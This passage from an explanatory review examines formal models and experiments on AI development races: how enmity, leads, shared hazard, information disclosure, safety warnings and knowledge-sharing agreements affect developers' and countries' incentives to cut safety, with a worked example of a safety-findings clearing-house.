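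These results depend on the assumption that precautions reduce speed. Suppose that full safety reduces a team's speed by *w* units instead of 1. The same steps then give a safety level of Δ/(*we*). If a shared method halves *w*, safety in the high-enmity case doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. But if a shared finding helps the second team halve the lead, safety falls from 0.3 to 0.15. A finding that did both would leave safety at 0.3. A useful safety method shared through a clearing-house could therefore fail to make the race safer if it also helped the second team catch up.

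Bova and colleagues try to reduce enmity with a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. A team then has less to lose if a rival wins. For example, if enmity is 1, the winner gives away half of its prize, and each team minds the donations 40% as much as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 0.625. With a lead of 0.3, safety then rises from 0.3 to 0.48. They find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, although each has to believe that the winner will pay.

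Developers may not calculate this carefully. Evolutionary models of AI races instead have them learn from each other's success. In one of several such models, *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who neglect safety avoid the cost of precautions and move faster, but put themselves at risk. According to Bova and colleagues' summary of this research, companies often ignore safety norms unless policy gives them a reason to follow them.

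In the case above, Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone knows the size of the lead. They find that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous, while *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that it can raise or lower the risk.

### When two countries accelerate

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would choose to race. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less attention to risk. One country is certain to build AGI first and gets *A*, while the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability *x*, less than ½. Both countries lose *K* if either accelerates, because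 a rushed AGI could endanger everyone.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from ½ to 1 − *x*. It gains (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by doing so and loses *K*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *K*, and a coordination game if *K* is larger.

For example, let *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| A country's expected payoff | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 25 |
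|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. When it is 25, neither wants to accelerate first, so mutual caution is stable. But mutual acceleration is also stable, so each country needs to be confident that the other is holding back. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise verification and a shared view of how large the danger is.

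Mutual acceleration persists in the second column because the model assigns both countries the full loss from the danger as soon as one accelerates. The other can then accelerate without adding to that loss, so following is worth 16 however terrible the disaster would be. Abraham and colleagues list this as a simplification that later work could relax. If the second country to accelerate added a further loss of 20, following would leave it 4 worse off. With a first loss of 25 as well, caution would be the best choice whatever the other country did.

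Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose between caution and acceleration repeatedly until AGI arrives, with smaller returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Suppose the shared loss is again 10. In each round without AGI, each country gets 3 if both are cautious and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 4. If each country had to choose one policy permanently, both would accelerate. But each can instead threaten to accelerate in every later round if the other accelerates once.

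When AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, this threat deters countries from accelerating. A country that accelerated would gain 3.4 from a better chance at AGI this round and a higher immediate return, but it would lose 19 from the race that followed. When the chance is 80%, accelerating would gain it 13.2 and lose it only 10.25, so cooperation breaks down. Countries that think AGI is close have less future cooperation to lose. The threat also works only if each country can detect that the other has accelerated.

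### How much speed competition adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI laboratories. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. Slower development gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, but leaves people exposed to each generation of models for longer.

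Suppose one of three laboratories considers delaying by a month. It would lose 0.25% of its expected value because its profits would come later, and another 2.5% because it would be less likely to win the market. It controls only a third of the industry's danger, so it accepts the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger over the period, by at least 3 × 2.75% = 8.25%. A rule that delayed all three laboratories together would leave their relative positions unchanged, so it would be worth accepting for a reduction of 0.25%.

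Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for a laboratory's neglect of the danger it imposes on the others, and "contest" for the struggle for the market. Gan can remove either one from the model.

| | Reduction in hazard that justifies a month's delay | Share of computing spent on capabilities | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
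| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff takes 18 months in the race and 69 months under the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the two cases. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%, because the two forces multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the race carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the hazard externality accounts for the larger share.

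These sizes are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces that half. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no contest strength can do this, because the other forces in the model already push laboratories past 50%. Gan reports median estimates of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers, though those estimates do not assume a rapid takeoff.

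Gan's model also treats safety effort as fixed, so it explains why laboratories move too fast better than it explains why they spend too little on safety. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the probability of catastrophe in the race falls from 75% to 54%. The laboratories offset part of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of computing power. The model probably overstates this shift, because it does not count the revenue laboratories would lose by taking the extra computing power from customers.

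If one laboratory alone adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce capability research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, only 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring. Gan predicts that the White House accord six technology companies signed in September will not slow the race, because it calls for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

The probability of catastrophe also rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two laboratories to 81% with four. Gan cites related 2026 work by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, who find that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

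If every laboratory published all of its capability findings immediately, no laboratory could get ahead. Each would also take into account all the danger its research added, because its findings would advance everyone's models. In Gan's model, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result that a smaller lead makes a race more dangerous, because their second team can still win by cutting corners, which is impossible when everyone shares the same frontier. Partial sharing could narrow the lead without removing the prize. Gan notes that real publication comes late, leaves out private research and reaches foreign rivals.

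### When shared danger slows the race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies would slow down out of self-interest. They were responding to Dario Amodei's call in September to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up.

In the model, two companies see each other's progress and can choose any speed, from a complete pause to full speed, at any moment. A safety threshold marks how capable AI can be without danger, and it rises at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. While the more advanced company is above the threshold, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. The companies can avoid this risk by pacing, which means keeping their AI's capability level with the threshold as it rises.

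Suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's profits by 20% a year, that its rival doing the same lowers them by 10% a year, and that the threshold rises at half of full speed. For simplicity, assume the annual risk of disaster above the threshold is constant.

Profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race and by 5% if both pace. When the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, both companies earn more by racing, and pacing from a level start cannot last. If one company has a lead and its rival will race whatever happens, the leader gives up half of its 20% growth, or 10% a year, by slowing to the threshold's pace. When the risk is above 10%, the leader prefers to slow down anyway, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and both companies prefer pacing.

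In general, if a company's profits rise at rate *α* with its own development and fall at rate *β* with its rival's, the lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*. When the danger grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace the constant risk with an equivalent average.

The companies therefore have a collective action problem only in the middle range. Below it, they race because racing pays them both, and an agreement between them would not help. The public may still want them to slow down, because the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose only their own profits in a disaster. If they also cared about other people's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

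Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because a company that slows to the threshold's speed gives up less growth when the threshold rises faster. If the threshold rises at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example fall to 2% and 4%, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at a risk of 7% a year. A clearing-house that sped up safety research might have this effect. But the threshold in the model rises by itself, without any company paying for it, so the model does not include free-riding on safety research.

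Even when the risk is high, companies that are already far above the threshold may keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up can be worse for them. Pacing is also harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress for a while.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. In its model, the winner gains a large advantage, and the risk of coming second makes waiting less attractive. Suppose, for example, that A is sure B will deploy a system this year with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which everyone loses *L*. If deploying first would replace that risk with an equal one from A's own system, A expects to lose 0.1*L* either way. Its decision then depends only on whether it prefers first place to second, whatever the size of *L*.

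Much of the disagreement between these models comes from their different assumptions about how much danger one developer can remove by slowing down alone. In RAND's game, a developer can remove none once its rival has accelerated, so mutual acceleration remains stable even when the danger is enormous. In Gan's model, each laboratory controls a third of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader controls all of it until its rival catches up. A company that is level with its rival cannot lower the danger directly, but if it slows down, its rival becomes the leader and has its own reason to slow down.

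A developer will see little point in slowing down if it is sure that its rivals will soon have equally dangerous systems, but it has much more reason to slow down if it thinks its own model is the main danger.

### Whether racing serves the racers

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a race would not be in any country's interest, even the likely winner's. At first they grant much of what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI is feasible soon and that the first country to control it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all the others.

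Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the view of supporters of racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They think a race between two countries is worse than this, so they lower its value from 2 to 1.

A race would raise several largely separate risks. Even if researchers learned to make AI do what its developers intend, someone could misuse it, or a country could start a war to stop its rival from getting it first. Remedies include laws and treaties, which take time to make. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use to a country that would not stop if a model failed them.

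Lowering the payoff when both countries race does not end the dilemma by itself, because racing still gives 4 instead of 3 if the other country holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if it races. The extra danger can change a government's decision only if that decision affects what its rival does. Suppose a government thinks its rival will race with probability 80% if it races itself, but only 30% if it holds back. Its expected payoff is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 from racing and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 from holding back. With the supporters' original payoffs, racing would have given 2.4 and still been the better choice.

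Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning the race is worth as much as supporters of racing think. A small lead in AI may not bring military dominance, and a large one may be hard to keep. They note that AI companies cannot yet stop the most capable states from stealing their models, and that a country about to fall under a rival's control might sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. If the payoff from racing alone were less than 3, the game would become a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is stable.

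Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing might be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, though they are unsure of that. They respond that governments can make this situation less likely through cooperation and deterrence. Their argument applies less directly to companies. A company can profit from a lead of a few months without dominating anyone, and they do not count ordinary economic competition as a race to AGI.

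## Formal models of when rivals share what they know

A clearing-house that shared safety findings would also reveal some information about developers' capabilities. If a laboratory reports a dangerous ability in one of its models, for instance, its rivals learn that it can build a model with that ability. In formal models of AI races, learning how capable a rival is can make developers either more or less careful.

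### Unknown, private and public capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues solve their race model for three cases: unknown capabilities, where no team knows even its own; private capabilities, where each team knows only its own; and public capabilities, where every team knows everyone's. The calculations in the previous section were for the public case.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, while safety always ranges from 0 to 1. With a higher maximum, the outcome of the race depends more on capability and less on cutting safety.

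| Average probability of disaster | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Teams are most careful when they know nothing. In the second row, a fully safe team has an even chance of winning, and cutting its safety by 1 point would raise that chance by 1 percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to the team than losing, so this would raise its expected payoff by 0.005. But the cut would also add a 1-point risk of disaster to the half of races that the team would have won anyway, which would reduce its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains nothing by cutting safety.

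Developers know a good deal about their own models, and a clearing-house could not change that. It could only move developers from private towards public information, which helps in the second row and hurts in the third and fourth.

When capabilities are private, only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, even a strong team takes large risks if its rival is close behind. In the third row, the winner's safety falls below one half 25% of the time with private information, because both teams must be in the bottom half of the capability range. With public information, the winner's safety falls below one half whenever the teams' capabilities are within 0.5 of each other, which happens 44% of the time.

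In the second row, private information is more dangerous. Even a team with the maximum capability chooses a safety level of only 67%, because its rival may be close behind. If it knew it led by 0.5 or more, it would choose full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more of their knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it to themselves otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

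### When a small lead decides the race

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one state's score is *d* higher than its rival's, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives the leading state a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 73% chance if *m* is 10.

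Two evenly matched, fully safe states with an enmity of 1 each have an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, it gains a lead of 0.1. When *m* is 1, its payoff falls to 0.47, so it has no reason to make the cut. When *m* is 10, its payoff rises to 0.66, so both states have a reason to cut safety.

High decisiveness generally makes a race more dangerous, especially if rivals can see that they are level. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is higher.

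Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high once the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long a bomb would take, and they increased their spending enormously. By this reasoning, AI developers should be open about their capabilities early on and more guarded as they approach a breakthrough, though they may disagree about how close it is.

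Two Cold War races illustrate how both secrecy and openness can be dangerous. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were mass-producing long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. By the time the United States learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush, but it started the rush to launch satellites. Sputnik's launch in October 1957 showed the Americans how advanced the Soviet programme was, and they launched their own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

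Both models start by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, which does not fit an industry where several companies release AI systems. When the loser's safety also matters, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that developers take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. With unknown capabilities and an enmity of 1, safety can fall by half if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's.

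### Checking that rivals keep their promises

In these models, developers choose their safety level once and cannot make agreements. If developers can respond to each other over time, as in RAND's repeated game, they also need information to check whether the others are still holding back.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when a company can hide its advances until it deploys them. Suppose the safety threshold rises at half the full speed of development and deployment lags six months behind development. A company that secretly races while its rival keeps pace with the threshold can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before the rival notices.

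Bova and colleagues find that public information about capabilities often gives companies more reason to commit to a windfall clause. Companies that commit before a leader emerges also rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead.

A clearing-house might therefore try to confirm that members are keeping their promises without revealing how capable their models are. But evidence that a company has slowed down may also show how far it has got.

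### Warnings that speed up a rival

A company that warns others of a danger may reveal its own progress. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) begins with this episode and models a warning that helps defenders prepare but may also prompt a rival to speed up.

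In the model, a laboratory finds evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. The evidence would prove to a rival that the danger is real, which is a reason not to rush. But the rival also knows that advanced laboratories make such findings more often, so the evidence would suggest that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival might speed up for fear of falling behind.

For example, suppose 60% of these findings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival gains by speeding up only if the sender is at least 50% likely to be advanced. When the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 4, because it has a lead to protect, while a less advanced one loses 1. Publishing brings each laboratory a benefit of 2 but also a separate loss, a random amount between 0 and 10. The table shows what happens if a clearing-house offers a reward that raises the benefit to 4.

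| | Benefit of 2 | Benefit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that publish | 12% | 24% |
| Less advanced laboratories that publish | 18% | 36% |
| Chance that a warning speeds up the rival | 20% | 40% |
| Dangerous findings that lead the rival to speed up | 2.9% | 11.5% |

If the rival always sped up after a warning, no advanced laboratory would publish one, and the rival would be speeding up in response to laboratories that were not ahead. If it never sped up, 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and it would gain by speeding up. So it speeds up just often enough to keep the share of warnings from advanced laboratories at 50%. Doubling the benefit doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one speeds up the rival, so the rival speeds up four times as often.

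Ding shows that voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk when a laboratory's only reward for publishing them is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. The laboratory would not publish if it expected its rival's response to cancel the benefit. Outside payments remove this guarantee. A limited payment can reduce risk if laboratories have little of their own to lose from an accident, but payments above some level increase it. If laboratories also have a confidential channel, rivals may respond less often to each public warning.

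Ding notes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has said it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also use its knowledge to persuade a rival not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), takes its title from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

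In the model, two states compete to develop transformative AI, a breakthrough that would change their strategic position. They accumulate basic AI knowledge along the way, and their research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. The leader offers to share some of its discoveries if the laggard stops researching.

Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or if the laggard does research, the agreement ends and neither side cooperates again.

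In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a leader that has it alone, and 0.45 to each state once both have it. Sharing it moves 0.45 per period from the leader to the laggard. The states' combined payoff rises because the laggard stops its own research, which would have cost it 1 per period and caused accidents with an expected harm of 0.25 to each state.

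The leader could offer money instead, but then its lead would grow. Suppose it would stop paying once it was five discoveries ahead, because the laggard would then be too far behind to race. When the gap reached four, the laggard would expect the payments to end soon and would start racing while it still had a chance. The leader would foresee this and stop paying at four, so the laggard would start racing at three, and so on until neither would agree to the deal at all. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard's threat to resume racing stays credible. Money can still work in some cases, such as when discoveries come slowly, and sometimes it works where sharing does not.

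The laggard has to be close enough to worry the leader, but not so close that it would rather try to win. In the same example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of making a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI. Once one state has transformative AI, it gains 1 per period and the other loses 4.

| Discoveries by which the laggard trails | Laggard accepts | Leader accepts |
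|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No |

If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts this agreement at any distance but the leader never does, because the leader has less to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make the agreement easier to reach.

An agreement requires a medium-sized gap between the leader and the laggard only when basic AI is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing without a deal. If basic AI is less valuable, a laggard that is far enough behind either gives up or accepts a deal. If it is very valuable, no agreement is possible, whatever the gap.

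The agreement can work without perfect monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but it has to hide what it discovers, and an accident would expose it. If transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are very damaging, the laggard may do better to accept the leader's discoveries than to fund its own research.

In another extension, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the agreement requires the leader to share one discovery at fixed intervals. The laggard can easily check whether it has received one, but if it hasn't, it cannot tell whether the leader cheated or was unlucky. Suppose the interval is five periods, the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and it has just handed over its last unshared discovery. There is an 8% chance that it will have nothing to share next time, in which case the agreement will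 collapse even though nobody cheated.

In each extension, only one state's conduct is hidden. Stafford and Trager still think that real agreements would often need a way to detect large-scale cheating.

Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. American and Soviet negotiators at first wanted only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without the weapons objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and won promises of help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

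It is unclear how much of this restraint came from the exchange. Alliances protected many countries that might have wanted a bomb, and the scholar Dane Swango disputes that the United States saw the treaty as a trade. Some studies find that countries are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they receive help with civilian nuclear programs. An AI laggard could likewise use what it learned to get closer to the breakthrough it had promised not to pursue.

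A clearing-house could make restraint a condition of membership, but developers that are nearly level with each other would be unlikely to accept that condition, because each could still hope to win.

### When contributing pays

Members of a clearing-house could instead exchange findings without promising to stay out of the race. The condition below is an illustrative calculation that does not come from any of these papers.

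Suppose that there are *n* members, each with one finding, and that contributing it costs *c*. Each finding is worth *v* to every other member that receives it. The contributor loses *r* for each rival it helps, because that rival becomes a stronger competitor. Only members that contribute receive the others' findings, which makes the findings a club good. If all the others contribute, a member that does so too receives *n* − 1 findings and helps *n* − 1 rivals. Contributing therefore pays when

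(*n* − 1)(*v* − *r*) ≥ *c*.

If the clearing-house gave the findings to everyone, contributing would just cost a member *c* + (*n* − 1)*r*.

Suppose there are five members, with *v* = 3 and *c* = 8. If *r* = 0, a member that shares its finding gets 4 × 3 = 12 at a cost of 8, a net gain of 4. If *r* = 1.5, it would get only 4 × 1.5 = 6, a net loss of 2, so it keeps the finding to itself.

With *r* = 1.5, the five members do not have a collective action problem, because each would be worse off if all of them contributed. The public might still want them to share, and a government could make contributing worthwhile by paying each member 2.

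A larger membership sometimes strengthens the incentive to contribute. The table shows what a contributor gains from other members' findings, minus what it loses by helping rivals. Contributing is worthwhile if the result is at least 8.

| | *r* = 0 | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 members | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| 21 members | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Seven members are enough when *r* = 1.5. When *r* = 3, a contributor loses as much by helping each rival as it gains from that rival's finding, so no number is enough. If *r* is greater than *v*, each new member makes contributing less attractive.

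The clearing-house may also fail to get started. Even when *r* = 0, a company that expects only two others to contribute would gain 6 but lose 8 by joining, so it stays out. Joining is worthwhile only if at least four companies contribute at once, so the decision to join is a stag hunt.

The formula treats all members as equal, but the strongest developer may have little to learn from the others and a valuable lead to lose. For that company, *r* could exceed *v* even if the exchange suited everyone else. The formula also treats all findings as equal, so it omits the possibility that a member submits a trivial result and keeps its best work secret. As membership grows, findings may overlap, which would lower *v*.

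Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. A company that has already done the research for its own use may only have to write it up, so *c* could be much less than 8. A contributor also benefits if its rivals have fewer accidents. If each safer rival reduces the contributor's expected harm by 0.5, *r* falls from 1.5 to 1, and contributing breaks even with five members. Rules on who sees a finding, and when, might also lower *r*.

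The formula also leaves out what members do with the findings they receive. If a method halves the risk of an accident at each release but a company responds by releasing twice as often, the expected number of accidents stays the same. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* explores a similar problem, in which every developer learns a cheap way to align many AI systems. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* says that, under the underlying model, technical safety research alone may not be enough to make AI safe.

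Shared findings may also change which developers use a dangerous technology. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A finding that helped it catch up could therefore add another source of accidents, even if the finding made each system safer.

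## Experiments with people in simulated races

The race models assume that developers work out their best move and make it. Experimenters can check how real people behave by paying them to play a similar game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and had each run a company in a race for "technological supremacy".

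### A race for a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff. In units worth 2p, two Safe players earned 1 each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

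From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, or £2, and tied companies split the prize.

Only a company that won or tied the race risked an accident. If it had always chosen Unsafe, it had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything it had earned in the race, depending on the version of the game. If it had chosen Unsafe half the time, it faced half that risk. An accident did not harm the other company, so the experiment included the contest for a prize but not the danger that developers impose on each other.

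The table shows what a player could expect to earn if both players stuck to one choice throughout.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first column, both players earn slightly more if both are Unsafe, so they have no collective action problem. The other two columns look like a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other. But a player can also choose Unsafe just once, which is enough to beat a Safe rival by half a step in a nine-round race. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, this player has only a 10% chance of losing everything and can expect to earn 99 instead of 59.

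### What the players responded to

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the results did not support it.

The 10% version was added later, and its players differed from those in the other versions. For example, 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. The maximum risk has no significant effect after controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

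Players' attitude to risk, measured by which of six gambles they picked before the race, did not predict Unsafe choices either. The gambles ranged from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 70% of the time.

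The size of this effect is uncertain. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the main analysis estimates a 1.9-fold increase. An alternative analysis, which allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others overall, estimates a 1.3-fold increase that narrowly misses statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that players were reacting to the whole race so far, so the figures do not isolate the effect of one move.

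The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In a simpler analysis that averaged over all these situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The experiment gives only limited support to the race models' prediction that a team close behind will cut safety to overtake.

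Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model, in which simulated players tend to adopt strategies that earn more. The players have four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one after starting with Safe and the other after starting with Unsafe. If players respond strongly to earnings, always Unsafe wins out when the maximum risk is 10%, copying after an Unsafe start wins out at 60%, and copying after a Safe start wins out at 90%.

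The strategy of starting Safe and then copying the rival does well partly because of a quirk in the rules. Against an Unsafe rival, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind and loses the race, and so avoids the danger. An AI developer could not count on this, because its rival's accident might hurt it too.

The model matches the real players only if its simulated players barely respond to earnings. If one strategy earned 50 units more than another, a player comparing the two would switch to it only 62% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the four strategies after seeing the results, so the model offers an explanation of the data but does not test that explanation.

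Every version of the experiment had a rival and a prize for winning, so the experiment cannot show how much competition adds to risk-taking. That would require a comparison with people who developed the technology alone or shared the prize equally.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Experiments on climate cooperation include the shared danger that the race experiment left out. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

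Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. They bought 150.9 on average, or 75% of the maximum of 200, and eight of the ten avoided the loss. Other groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. They bought 77.2 on average, or 39% of the maximum, and all ten suffered the loss.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not stop groups from cooperating. When the threshold was 150 chips and the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, groups bought 155.5 chips on average, and all ten avoided the loss.

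The difference comes from how much one student can do to prevent the loss. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine members buy 15 chips each. The tenth member can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05. A €1 chip therefore returns €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group, so the students face a prisoner's dilemma.

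If the threshold lies in a range *w* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is at least €1 only if *w* is 15.8 or less. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction by adding three narrower ranges, with 100 new students for each.

| Threshold | Average number of chips bought | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
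|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between the second and third rows, as the formula predicted. The other six groups in the second row still had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding the loss, while no group in the third row had any chance. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half, but still no group avoided the loss.

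### A warning halfway through

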